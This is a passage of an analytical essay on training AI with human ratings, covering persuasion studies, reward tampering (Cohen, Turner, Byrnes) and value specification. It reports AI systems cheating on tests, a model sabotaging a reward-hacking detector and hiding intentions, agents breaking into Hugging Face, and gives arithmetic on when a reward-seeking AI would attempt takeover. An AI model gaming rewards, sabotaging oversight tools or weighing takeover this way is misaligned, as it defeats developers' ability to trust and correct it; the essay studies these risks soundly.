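|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about 1 point, which could be due to chance. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations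 by 21.3 pence per person and the fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted opinion change better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners could hardly tell true claims from false ones, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

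These results are only indirect evidence about training. The researchers prompted the models to persuade and didn't train them on listeners' reactions. The listeners were also giving opinions on policy, where changing someone's view isn't in itself a mistake, and they had no source to check and no reward for being right. The finding about false claims does carry over to training. If reviewers respond to the number of claims and can't tell which are true, training on their verdicts rewards a system for making more claims, whether or not they are accurate.

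Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 to 1.9 points and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. That fading is reassuring for someone who worries about elections, but it doesn't protect training, because a rating goes into the data as soon as the reviewer gives it.

### Judgement tuned to familiar persuaders

Yudkowsky argues that training on human ratings would eventually defeat any reviewer. He imagines an AI that produces sentences and an operator who rates each one's apparent value from 1 to 100. For simplicity, he assumes the AI cares only about the next rating and can't seize the rating button. People evolved their ability to recognise good arguments among other people who were trying to persuade them, so it should withstand roughly the pressure that human persuaders can apply. But the AI is useful only if its sentences get higher ratings than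 a person's would, so it has to search harder than a person does. Past some point, the sentences with the highest ratings would be super-stimuli for human judgement, and he expects them to work in ways people can't foresee.

One reply is that nobody needs to search that hard, because many copies of a system that performs at about human level would already be very useful. Yudkowsky answers that matching a person closely is harder than surpassing one. For example, a program that plays Go exactly like a particular master is harder to build than one that beats him.

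The evolutionary argument is a good reason to expect a limit, but it doesn't show where the limit lies. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models out-persuaded the best human persuaders available, but the models did it by the familiar method of giving lots of facts, and they lost their lead when they had to write at human speed. This doesn't suggest that some sentences can overpower the listener. It isn't evidence against such sentences either, since nobody had optimised the models against listeners' reactions. People can also delay a decision or ask somebody else, which the operator in Yudkowsky's example doesn't do.

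*Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) simulates an extreme case, a person who never learns. The simulated person wanders over a grid and has five needs, ordered as in the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy from food and shelter up to self-fulfilment. It goes to the most attractive place it knows for its most basic unmet need and stays until that need is met, unless a more basic one becomes urgent. At first, the attractive places are also the ones that meet its needs. An optimiser then redesigns the places that offer belonging to increase either the number of needs the person meets (*flourishing*) or the time spent at such places (*engagement*).

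Optimising for flourishing also raised engagement, but optimising for engagement raised both only for a while, and then flourishing fell. The optimiser had found places that were very attractive but hardly met the need. If a place meets a need a quarter as fast, the person stays there at least four times as long and has less time for higher needs. Lehman built these conditions into the model and says that the results are intuitive given the assumptions, so the simulation isn't evidence about real people. The over-optimisation also depends on the simulated person's responses never changing, whereas real people sometimes delete the app.

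### Making work easier to check

The evidence for premise 3 is fairly good where people rate work that they can't check, so the main remedies try to raise q.

One response is to give reviewers help from AI. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judges couldn't read. The judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without the debate. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, presumably because each debater's opponent had a reason to expose its errors. However, the questions had definite answers, and the judges could see which quotations from the story were genuine. Wen and colleagues noted the same year that most studies of AI assistance hadn't tested it on errors that mislead people.

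Williams and colleagues had a second AI model, working without a person, judge the training conversations and remove the harmful ones. This reduced the harm in some settings, but in the booking task the system stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder for a judge to object to. For example, it asked users whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

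Another remedy is to wait for results before rating. A traveller who gives a thumbs-up to a bad booking will change her mind at the airport, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion fades, which suggests that later ratings would reflect much less of the persuader's influence. But waiting slows training, and some harm can't be undone by the time it shows. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the consequences to get feedback in hindsight without the wait. The delay also has to be long enough for the harm to show. In one of Williams and colleagues' settings, users rated the system after acting on its advice, but harmful choices that felt good at first led to higher ratings, so the system learned to leave out the drawbacks.

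The third remedy is to train on tasks where a program or a reference answer can show whether the work is right. Wen and colleagues did this in an additional run that rewarded true correctness. The model became more accurate, and it misled reviewers far less often when it was wrong. Chandna and colleagues' repaired experiment also suggests that this helps, although their reward model still only predicted people's preferences. Giving the reward model the story was enough to make accuracy worth learning. But an automatic check covers only what it tests. In the programming experiment, the model learned to pass the two simple tests with programs that didn't work.

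## Do trained systems pursue the signal itself?

The model earned a high reward for the programs that passed two simple tests but did not work. It may have been pursuing the reward, it may have learned a habit of writing code that passes simple tests, or it may have taken passing the tests to be its task. All three explanations predict the same behaviour as long as passing tests is the only way to earn a reward.

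A system that pursues the signal itself would behave differently from one that pursues something else once it could raise its score without doing its usual work. According to premise 4, a capable enough optimiser then settles where the signal is highest. This is nearly true by definition for an agent that chooses its actions to get reward. But the training program is what searches for high reward, and the system it produces may pursue something else.

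### An agent that tests where its reward comes from

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that advanced systems will go after the signal. Cohen explained the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. It starts from an imaginary box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and is never wrong. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. Two explanations fit everything the agent has seen so far:

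- the *distal* model: reward is the number on the box
- the *proximal* model: reward is the number that the camera sees

An agent that believes the distal model will try to improve the world. One that believes the proximal model could do just as well by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The box already measures the goal perfectly, so a better measure wouldn't help. This is why Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming", which suggests that designers could avoid the problem by specifying the reward more carefully.

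The conclusion that the agent will take control of the number rests on six assumptions.

| Assumption | Reason to expect it | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do | In a series of unfamiliar video games, it has to work out what each one rewards | Narrow tasks that a fixed routine can handle |
| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and takes the value of information into account | Ordinary progress in reinforcement learning probably leads there | An agent built to expect the worst from anything untried |
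| 3. It has no overwhelming bias towards the distal model | An agent that already understands cameras and computers can easily represent the proximal model | A chess program, for which "I win" is far simpler than a theory about the computer that records wins |
| 4. Testing the two models is cheap | A clever agent can usually find a cheap experiment | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
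| 5. Some course of action would give it lasting control of the signal | An agent at work in the real world has very many options | An agent sealed off from the outside world |
| 6. It can beat a weaker opponent wherever winning is possible | It plans better than the opponent | Opponents of equal ability |

A small calculation shows how assumptions 2, 3 and 4 depend on one another. Let p be the probability that the agent gives to the proximal model, r its average reward per step for honest work, and T the number of steps it cares about. Suppose that a test costs it one step's reward. If the proximal model proves right, the agent can collect a reward of 1 at every later step, and otherwise it returns to honest work. The test is worthwhile if

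p > r / ((1 − r) × (T − 1))

With r = 0.5, an agent that cares about 5 steps should run the test only if p is above one in four, while an agent that cares about a million steps should run it if p is above about one in a million. A chess program might give the proximal model a probability of one in a trillion, and then it has no reason to test it even if it cares about a million steps. The calculation leaves out the possibility that somebody notices the test and switches the agent off, which is why Cohen also needs assumptions 5 and 6.

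The test will support the proximal model, because when paper covers the box, the agent receives the number on the paper. Hear This Idea's hosts suggested training the agent out of this model by covering the box a few times and telling it that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the proximal model would still fit with a small amendment: reward is what the camera sees unless somebody has pressed the button that cancels it. Many such complications might make the model too elaborate for the agent to consider, and he would like researchers to find out.

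### Reward as reinforcement

The hosts also raised Alex Turner's objection that "reward is not the optimization target". He had in mind algorithms such as PPO, which trained Metoyer's agents in the key-and-door task. In these algorithms, reward acts on the network from outside by strengthening whatever computations came before it.

Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's routines for spotting, picking up and carrying rubbish. Later the robot learns what the button does. It could press the button itself, but that would train it to press buttons and leave the rubbish where it is. If the robot makes decisions by thinking about rubbish, it would count that as a bad outcome, so it has a reason to leave the button alone. It would then be reasoning like the agent that judges the future by its present reward function, although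 nobody designed it to.

Turner argues that selecting systems for high reward need not produce systems that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects equally. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet most people don't make that their main aim. Proofs that a learning algorithm will find the highest reward don't show that trained systems will seek it, because they assume that the learner tries everything often enough. If that assumption held for people, everybody would end up travelling across the world to take the most rewarding drug.

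*Models Don't "Get Reward"* applies this to training on human approval. The training program only changes the model, but people often argue that a model will learn to deceive its raters because deception gets it more reward, which assumes that the model is trying to get reward.

One of Cohen's replies is that a system could hardly earn far more reward than any person without trying to. This isn't convincing, because a system that can't tamper with the signal earns more reward than any person exactly when it does the task better than any person. Its success therefore doesn't show which of the two it is trying to do.

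His other reply is better. A generally useful agent has to find out what its task is as it goes along, so it must treat some observation as evidence about its goal. This might be the score on the screen for a game-playing agent, or the user saying "perfect" for an assistant. Whether or not we call that observation "reward", it reaches the agent through a physical channel that the agent can interfere with. He also thinks evolution is a poor guide because it selects only on what has actually happened. It hasn't had time to adapt people to a world with sperm banks, whereas a training program with a model of the world can test a policy on situations that have never occurred.

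But a system can use a signal as evidence about its goal without the signal becoming the goal. Someone who checks a thermometer because they want a warm room won't hold a match under it. Cohen would say that this person has a strong bias towards the distal model, and he accepts that a system with this bias is safe from this failure. In his view, "it wants to win at chess" and "it believes that reward comes from winning at chess" describe the same system. The disagreement is therefore mostly about assumption 3, and about what could give a trained system such a bias.

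Turner's answer in 2022 relied on the order in which a system learns. The robot becomes good at handling rubbish before it knows about any button, so reward strengthens thoughts about rubbish. This answer doesn't work for language models, because they have read about reward and about AI systems that pursue it before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since conceded this and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did then, but he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that puts reward first.

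### A value function that stays wrong

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts more of Cohen's argument. Many reinforcement learners have a *value function*, which estimates how much future reward a plan will bring. Byrnes agrees that an agent that chose plans using a perfectly accurate value function would almost certainly try to wirehead. But a value function can misjudge wireheading, and he thinks his own does. He knows that an electrode in the right part of his brain would make pressing its switch feel extremely important, but knowing this doesn't make him crave one. He expects that he would become addicted if he used it.

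The standard update rule shows why the first try matters so much:

new estimate = old estimate + a × (reward received − old estimate)

Suppose dinner gives a reward of 1 and the electrode a reward of 10, a is 0.5, and the agent's estimate for the untried electrode is 0. The agent chooses dinner every time, so its estimate for the electrode never changes. A single use of the electrode would raise that estimate to 5, and from then on the agent would choose the electrode.

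Byrnes suggests that designers could deliberately keep the value function wrong. Its purpose is loosely described as predicting reward, but designers want a system that works. He compares it to a GAN's discriminator, which can be too good at detecting fakes to train the generator.

The weak point in this proposal is the training on imagined situations that Cohen describes. If the value function learns from outcomes predicted by the agent's model of the world, its estimate for the electrode can rise before the agent has ever used it. This training makes an agent better at almost everything else, so designers would want to keep it but exclude plans to use the electrode. Most reinforcement learning research also takes place in closed simulations where tampering is impossible, so an algorithm could perform very well there and still produce a wireheading agent elsewhere. Byrnes calls wireheading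 plausible but not inevitable.

### Where the predictions differ

| Situation | Cohen | Turner | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal is out of reach | The system does its task | The system does its task | The system does its task |
| The signal comes within reach | It takes control if it can do so safely | It leaves the signal alone, unless training has already strengthened thoughts about reward | It leaves the signal alone until it has tried controlling it |
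| It can do the task, but nobody will record a reward | It has no reason to do the task | It does the task anyway | It does the task at first, then loses interest if it is still learning |
| The system becomes more capable | Taking control becomes more likely | Capability alone makes no difference | It depends on how designers train the value function |

Turner has proposed a test based on the middle two rows. He would consider himself wrong if a system trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward, met two conditions. Across many kinds of task, it would have to choose reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70 per cent of the time. It would also have to try to influence the signal itself, for instance by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

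Cohen's view is harder to test on present systems. He told the podcast Hear This Idea that an agent too weak to take over would gain nothing by tampering, because people would switch it off. On his account, a system that pursued reward intelligently would behave well until it could take over. Good behaviour today therefore doesn't count against his view, and clumsy cheating that people easily catch supports it only weakly.

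### What recent systems do

The clearest example of a learned habit is that several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, retells OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. Models trained on it learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used their answers to train further models. The habit outlasted the reward that produced it, as Turner's account would predict. A system that pursued a high score would have had no reason to bring up goblins in conversations that nobody was scoring.

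In November 2025, Anthropic published an experiment testing what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards and trained it in real programming environments. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to deceive people and sabotage work. Anthropic reported that when researchers asked the model to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code about 12 per cent of the time. When they asked about its goals, about half of its answers came with private reasoning in which it planned to hide bad intentions.

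The researchers then changed the training instructions to describe cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Forbidding cheating had the opposite effect, according to The Decoder's title.

This is good evidence for part of Turner's view. The rewards and the cheating were practically the same under both sets of instructions, but the resulting models behaved very differently elsewhere. How a system turns out therefore depends on how it interprets the behaviour that training strengthens, as well as on the reward. A model that learns to cheat against instructions may also learn that it is the kind of system that breaks rules. The sabotage is harder to interpret, because a model that wanted reward would have a motive to weaken a tool for catching cheats, but so would a model that had become generally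 hostile to its developers. The researchers had also given the model its first ideas about cheating, so the percentages don't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

Cheating is now common enough to make capabilities hard to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 it put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR doesn't regard these figures as robust, but the highest is more than twenty times the lowest, which shows that the model often raised its score without doing what the testers wanted.

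This doesn't show why the model cheated. A test of this kind normally gives the model no reward in the training sense, so the cheating could be a habit from training. The model might also have concluded that passing the check was the task, or it might have wanted reward and thought it was still in training. A system that planned for long-term reward, as Cohen describes, would probably have cheated less openly.

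The case that looks most like Cohen's argument is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Under Assumptions 1 and 2, we would expect agents to be curious about where their score comes from. But a student who reads the mark scheme before an exam may care about the mark or about the subject, and in either case needs to know what counts as a good answer. We could tell the two motives apart only afterwards, if the agents could do the task well without a score or get the score without doing the task.

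The reasons agents give for their actions don't settle the matter either. Turner points out that a model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do this" might want reward for its own sake, want it for some further purpose, use the word loosely for doing well, or repeat what it has read about how AI systems think. He counts how rarely Denison and colleagues found tampering as support for his own prediction, but the support is mild because training on easier kinds of gaming made tampering more likely in the same experiment.

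None of these cases meets Turner's test, so they don't establish premise 4 in its literal form for trained systems. There is good evidence for a weaker version, that training strengthens high-scoring behaviour a system happens to find, including behaviour its designers would reject, and that the system may carry this behaviour into situations where it isn't rewarded. This is a serious enough problem for anyone who needs honest reports, but it doesn't imply that the report-writer will go looking for the ratings file.

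### Would a system that wanted reward be harmless?

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, develops a version of the idea that a machine that wanted only a high number might be harmless to others. It compares the desire for reward to hunger, which most people satisfy honestly but which could drive almost anybody to steal. On this view, developers make a reward-seeking system dangerous when they leave deception as its best way of getting reward. If they punish the deception they catch, they may select for a system that hides it better.

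Under the proposal, developers would after each task give such a system nearly all the reward it seeks, unless someone catches it undermining them, plus a small bonus for good work. This can take few resources. If a system seeks a training update based on a high reward, developers can compute the update on a copy of the network that they never use.

The system then has a lot to lose. If it gets 99 per cent of what it could want by cooperating, and is 95 per cent sure that its developers will keep their word, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94 per cent. If cooperation gave it only half of what it wanted, the threshold would fall to about 48 per cent.

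Redwood Research lists several ways that satisfying a system's inexpensive desires could go wrong. The system might become lazy if reward was what kept it working after its code had repeatedly failed. If it also had a more ambitious aim, that aim would then drive its behaviour. Developers also have to find out what the system wants, which the proposal considers probably the biggest obstacle at present. When its author offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a guaranteed charity donation and a 90 per cent chance of whatever inexpensive thing it wanted most, the model denied having preferences of this kind.

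Cohen expects much worse because he has in mind a different agent, one that seeks high reward for as long as possible, so anything that could ever interrupt the signal matters to it. If it could raise its chance of maximum reward over the next million years from 99.9999 to 99.99999 per cent, it would do so, however much that harmed anyone else. When Hear This Idea's host suggested that it could simply shut people out and hold paper in front of the camera, Cohen asked, "what if a comet comes?" Changing a number in its own memory wouldn't be enough either, because people might notice and switch it off, so it would need control over them first. University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports the conclusion that such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

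Using other AI systems as guards might not help. Cohen argues that if the guards also want reward, the most capable system can offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and the guards would have no reason to refuse.

The two pictures differ mainly in how far ahead the system's desire for reward extends. Suppose developers give a system 99 per cent of the maximum reward every year, but have a 1 per cent chance each year of switching it off. The system can expect about 99 years' worth of full reward. If a successful takeover would secure a million years' worth, the system should attempt one as soon as its chance of success exceeds about one in 10,000. A system that cares only about the reward for its current task would need a 99 per cent chance of success, because a takeover could add at most the missing 1 per cent.

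Cohen accepts that a sufficiently short-sighted agent wouldn't behave as he fears, but adds that an agent with an hour to maximise its reward might break the clock. One of his designs seals the system in a room with its operator and has it care only about rewards that arrive before the door opens. Redwood Research doesn't count a desire for reward as easy to satisfy if the system wants reward as a means to long-term power. It also expects its proposal to fail eventually for a system far more powerful than humanity, since even a short-sighted system gains a little from a takeover that is certain to succeed.

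Wireheading could be nearly harmless in a short-sighted system that is too weak to win, and catastrophic in a far-sighted one that is strong enough. Training may not determine which of these developers get. If nothing carries over between training tasks, a system that wants reward only for the present task and one that wants reward forever will behave alike and earn the same ratings. Developers could try to tell them apart by offering a choice between a reward now and a larger one later, but a far-sighted system that understood the test would have a reason to choose the immediate reward.

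## What was the intended objective?

A system's behaviour counts as a failure only if its developers wanted something else, whether the system wants reward for one task or forever. Premise 5 is that there is a fact about what the developers wanted. Natural selection is a useful first test of this premise because it produced capable optimisers and nobody intended anything by it.

### Evolution without an intention

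In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use evolution as evidence that training will produce systems with unintended goals. A squirrel that hoarded nuts in order to have descendants, they argue, would need to understand winter, food and mating. Squirrels had to survive winters long before any brain could understand these things, so selection favoured those with a simple urge to hoard. The urge is crude, and in several studies squirrels failed to recover more than 70 per cent of their nuts. Beavers plug holes where they hear running water, but ignore a visible leak that experimenters have silenced.

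Human tastes arose in the same way. Genes could more easily link pleasure to the taste of sugar than to a concept of nutrition, which our early ancestors lacked. While food was scarce, sweet things were usually nutritious, and well-fed people had more descendants. Technology then removed the limits that had tied taste to nutrition, and the tastiest foods are now unhealthy. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue by Zack M. Davis between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, the pessimist extends the argument to parental love. Industrial societies give parents many ways to help their children that don't spread their genes, and people who could move their minds into computers would have no reason to keep DNA at all.

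Yudkowsky and Soares say that love is no less precious for having begun as a by-product, and that nobody has a duty to maximise their descendants. So people are glad about Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of a goal gone wrong. The two warn that AI developers are in evolution's position but, unlike evolution, have something to lose.

### Selection and learning

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who considers evolution a poor guide to AI training, replies that nothing misgeneralised when people came to like ice cream. When somebody eats it, the brain's reward system responds and makes that person more likely to eat it again, as reward normally does. (Somebody who has never tasted ice cream doesn't crave it, just as Byrnes doesn't crave the electrode.) Our ancestors learned in the ancestral environment and each of us learns from scratch in the modern one, so nobody learned in the first and then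 moved to the second.

Pope adds that evolution can't intervene during a person's life to change a reward that has gone wrong, whereas developers choose both the training data and the rewards. He thinks an AI system would acquire its equivalent of a taste for ice cream only if it were rewarded for the unwanted behaviour during training.

The usual reply is that the comparison treats selection across generations as the training, not learning within a lifetime. Selection favoured genes that left more copies, and those genes built a reward system that responds to sugar. That reward system is a product of the training, so pointing out that people follow it doesn't refute the comparison.

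Liking ice cream exactly follows the brain's reward, which is the score for learning, but it may lower the number of descendants, which is the score for selection. Both sides therefore have a point. Pope's account makes the example a case of reward gaming, in which a learner follows a reward that no longer tracks nutrition. Developers risk the same problem whenever they use a simple reward because the correct one is too hard to write. But his reply does weaken the argument from evolution that a trained system will pursue something unrelated to its rewards. He is also right that developers have a remedy that evolution lacked, if they notice the problem.

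Selective breeding is a better comparison in one respect, because a breeder has a goal. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* points out that farmers breed cows for milk, and nobody insists that they are "really" breeding them for fitness. By the same standard, selection shaped people to mate, hunt, gather food, find allies and avoid disease. People want to do most of those things, so the match between training and result looks quite good.

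But breeding can also go wrong, as it did in two experiments the pessimist describes earlier in the dialogue. Choosing the hens that laid the most eggs in each coop produced bullies that reduced their neighbours' laying. The breeders wanted eggs, so this was a failure by their own standard. The other experiment selected insects for small populations and produced insects that ate larvae instead of breeding less. The populations did shrink, which was all that the experimenters had selected for, so the result is a failure only if they hoped the insects would breed less.

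### Growing populations and falling fertility

Population growth seems to show that human desires still serve reproduction well. Perhaps 5 million people were alive when farming began, and more than 8 billion are alive now. Falling fertility seems to show the opposite. Women worldwide had about five children on average in the 1960s and have a little over two today. In South Korea the average was 0.75 in 2024, and if it stayed there, each generation would be little more than a third the size of the one before.

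Selection acts on how common a gene is compared with its rivals, and neither figure measures that. If everybody has twice as many descendants, no gene gains on any other. The growth was also concentrated in a fairly short period, when better food and medicine had reduced deaths but births had not yet fallen. For most of history, parents had many children but lost about half of them, and the population grew so slowly that the average woman must have had only slightly more than two who grew up to have children of their own. The world average is close to two again, now that parents have few children and nearly all of them survive.

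Technology helped people keep their children alive, which served reproduction, but it also gave them contraception, which separated sex from having children. Better evidence that people don't aim to have as many descendants as possible is that very few men donate sperm as often as clinics allow. Whether humanity has "failed" at reproduction depends on whether success means more people, a larger share of genes or a longer-lasting species, and nobody ever set any of these as the goal.

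### What does a frog get wrong?

Philosophers ran into a similar difficulty in the 1980s, when they tried to explain how a brain state can be about something and can therefore be mistaken. A frog snaps at flies, but also at small dark pellets that an experimenter flicks past. It may be mistaking the pellet for a fly, or it may be correctly detecting a small dark moving thing that happens not to be food. If we say the response is about whatever triggers it ("fly or pellet or drifting seed"), the frog can never be wrong. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, and Jerry Fodor did most to make it famous.

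Fred Dretske proposed that what a learned response is about depends on what caused it during a learning period, so responding to anything else later is an error. Fodor objected that a pellet would also have caused the response during that period if anyone had shown one. The animal had therefore learned to respond to flies or pellets, and the teacher never found out. The same objection applies to any network trained on a limited set of examples.

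Three other answers disagree about whether the frog makes a mistake:

| Answer | What the frog's signal stands for | Snapping at a pellet | A gull sitting on a giant dummy egg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth Millikan: whatever must be there for the signal to do its job in feeding the frog | Food | An error | An error, because it isn't an egg |
| Karen Neander: the features to which selection shaped the visual cells to respond | A small dark moving thing | Correct | Correct, because it is large, greenish and speckled |
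| Fodor: the cause on which all the others depend | A small dark moving thing | Correct | Correct |

Fodor determines what a signal is about by checking which of its causes would still trigger it if the other did not. If flies turned white and stopped moving, frogs would ignore them but still snap at dark moving pellets. If small dark moving things no longer made frogs snap, flies wouldn't either. The response to flies depends on the response to small dark moving things, so the signal is about small dark moving things.

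On the last two answers, a gull responding to a super-stimulus makes no mistake in perception. Its response can still fail, because the stimulus does not supply what the detector exists to find. The definition can therefore still apply. Frogs snap because snapping fed their ancestors, and a plastic pellet doesn't feed a frog, however accurately the frog sees it. A biologist can define this failure by the history of selection, without referring to intention.

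That history fits several descriptions of success, though. The snaps that helped past frogs caught flies, food and protein, and led to more frogs, all at once. A plastic pellet fails on all of these descriptions, while a pellet of minced beef fails only because it isn't a fly. There is no designer to ask which description is right, and no further fact about frogs settles the question.

### Smiling faces

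One way to find out what objective was intended is to ask the developers. The oldest argument about whether this helps is over a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard. He suggested building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the fixed emotional values of more intelligent machines. In a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether such an AI would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

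Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this scenario contradictory because it assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that a larger network doesn't help if the training examples don't show which of the two the programmers want. The result looks stupid only to someone who already knows what they wanted. While the AI is weak it can't make molecular faces, so nobody labels one "not a smile". By the time it can make them, a vast number of tiny smiles outweighs its programmers' frowns.

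In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky explains that telling two things apart is different from deciding which category they belong to. An AI can detect that a molecular smiley face differs from a human face. But suppose it is trained with smiles as positive examples and frowns, cats, boats and cars as negative ones. One rule that fits all these examples counts molecular smiley faces as smiles, and another doesn't. The rule the AI learns depends on how it generalises, but the preferences of the people who chose the examples determine which rule is correct.

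He supports this by counting the possible rules. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels can take 2^65,536 forms, and the number of ways to sort those into smiles and non-smiles is 2 raised to that number. Nearly all the rules that fit any training set are therefore wrong somewhere. The count is correct but proves less than it seems to, because networks don't learn a random one of the rules that fit. In practice they generalise much more like people than this argument suggests, and a current language model will output "no" when asked whether molecular smiley faces are human happiness.

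Hibbard had already revised his plan in 2004 so that the AI would keep learning what happiness is from the agreement of the people it recognised. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful AI could then make things it would recognise as people agreeing. He also pointed out that a flawless smile detector wouldn't fix the plan, because the AI could wire real faces into permanent smiles. The exchange describes several failures that need different remedies.

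| Failure | With smiling faces | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The learned measure draws the line in the wrong place | It counts molecular faces as smiles | Better examples, or a system that generalises as people do |
| The measure is accurate, but isn't the goal | It counts only human smiles, and the AI forces people to smile | A different goal |
| The system understands the goal but doesn't act on it | It can explain why people would object, and goes ahead | A change in what the system wants |

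Later arguments about whether language models have refuted Yudkowsky mostly depend on which row he meant. In *Magical Categories* he describes the real problem as "one of communication", which corresponds to the first two rows. Other writers on AI risk have long stressed the last row, and say that a superintelligent system would know what people meant and not care. Language models are good evidence against the first row in ordinary cases, but weaker evidence about what happens when an optimiser searches for the highest score, as the dispute about the most face-like picture showed.

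For the last row, we have to look at what systems do. Chatbots usually do what their users meant, not just what they typed, so their understanding largely guides their behaviour. But there are clear exceptions. In 2025, after OpenAI's model o3 had cheated on a task, METR asked it ten times whether it had kept to the user's intentions. It answered no every time, so it didn't cheat because it had failed to learn what the user wanted.

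### "Be helpful" and "be rated helpful"

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that ratings can't specify which of two goals a system should adopt, because "do what helps" and "do what makes people say you helped" fit the training data equally well. This is true only if the raters are always right, because the second goal fits better when they make mistakes.

Suppose a reviewer rates 1,000 reports as good or bad and gets 20 wrong, each time by approving a long report that contains errors. Her ratings might track quality, with random slips 2 per cent of the time, or they might track her impression of each report, including her bias towards length. The random-slip explanation gives these exact ratings a probability of 0.98⁹⁸⁰ × 0.02²⁰. If the second explanation predicts every wrong rating, it gives them a probability of 1, which makes them more than 10⁴² times as likely as under the first. With 2,000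 ratings that follow the same pattern, the factor would be about 10⁸⁵.

More data from the same reviewer therefore makes things worse. "Be helpful" may have the advantage of being simpler, since it needs no account of the reviewer's weaknesses. That advantage is small if the weakness is as simple as a preference for long reports, and it doesn't grow with more data. Verdicts can distinguish the two goals only if they come from a better source and concern reports that the reviewer misjudged.

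A trained system need not adopt either goal. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that flattery in current chatbots is a habit that training strengthened because it worked, more like a squirrel's urge to hoard than a goal. The same arithmetic applies to habits, because a habit of writing what impresses the reviewer earns reward in the 20 cases where a habit of writing good reports doesn't.

### The pointers problem

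The examples so far assume that "good report" or "happy person" is well defined, even if it is hard to measure. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that the main difficulty lies in this assumption. People's values concern trees, cars and other people's happiness, none of which anyone observes directly. These are *latent variables*, parts of a person's model of the world that the person infers from what they see and hear.

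He imagines an AI that tries to learn somebody's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the pictures. In one world there is a genocide in a country that the pictures barely cover. The person misses it and ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. If a few pictures of mass graves appear, usually in news reports, the AI may conclude that the person wants genocides to stay out of the news. It has learned to improve the person's estimate of how well things are going, instead of how well they are actually going, which is what the person cared about.

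Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead works only if they can predict everything the actions will cause, have accurate enough beliefs about the world, and have concepts for the actions. Somebody from before modern science couldn't have ranked plans that involved genetic engineering.

An AI also cannot learn all of a person's values from their behaviour. You may care whether a stranger on another continent is happy, but if nothing you do affects that stranger, none of your choices shows it. The AI therefore has to predict the rest of a person's values from the small sample that their actions reveal, a task that de Font-Reaulx calls the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*.

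Some things people value may not exist. Wentworth's example is somebody who wants ghosts to be happy. They want the ghosts to actually be happy, so a comforting lie wouldn't give them what they want, but there are no ghosts for an AI to help. If the AI used the person's model of the world, it would make bad predictions, but its own, better model would contain nothing that corresponds to what the person cares about.

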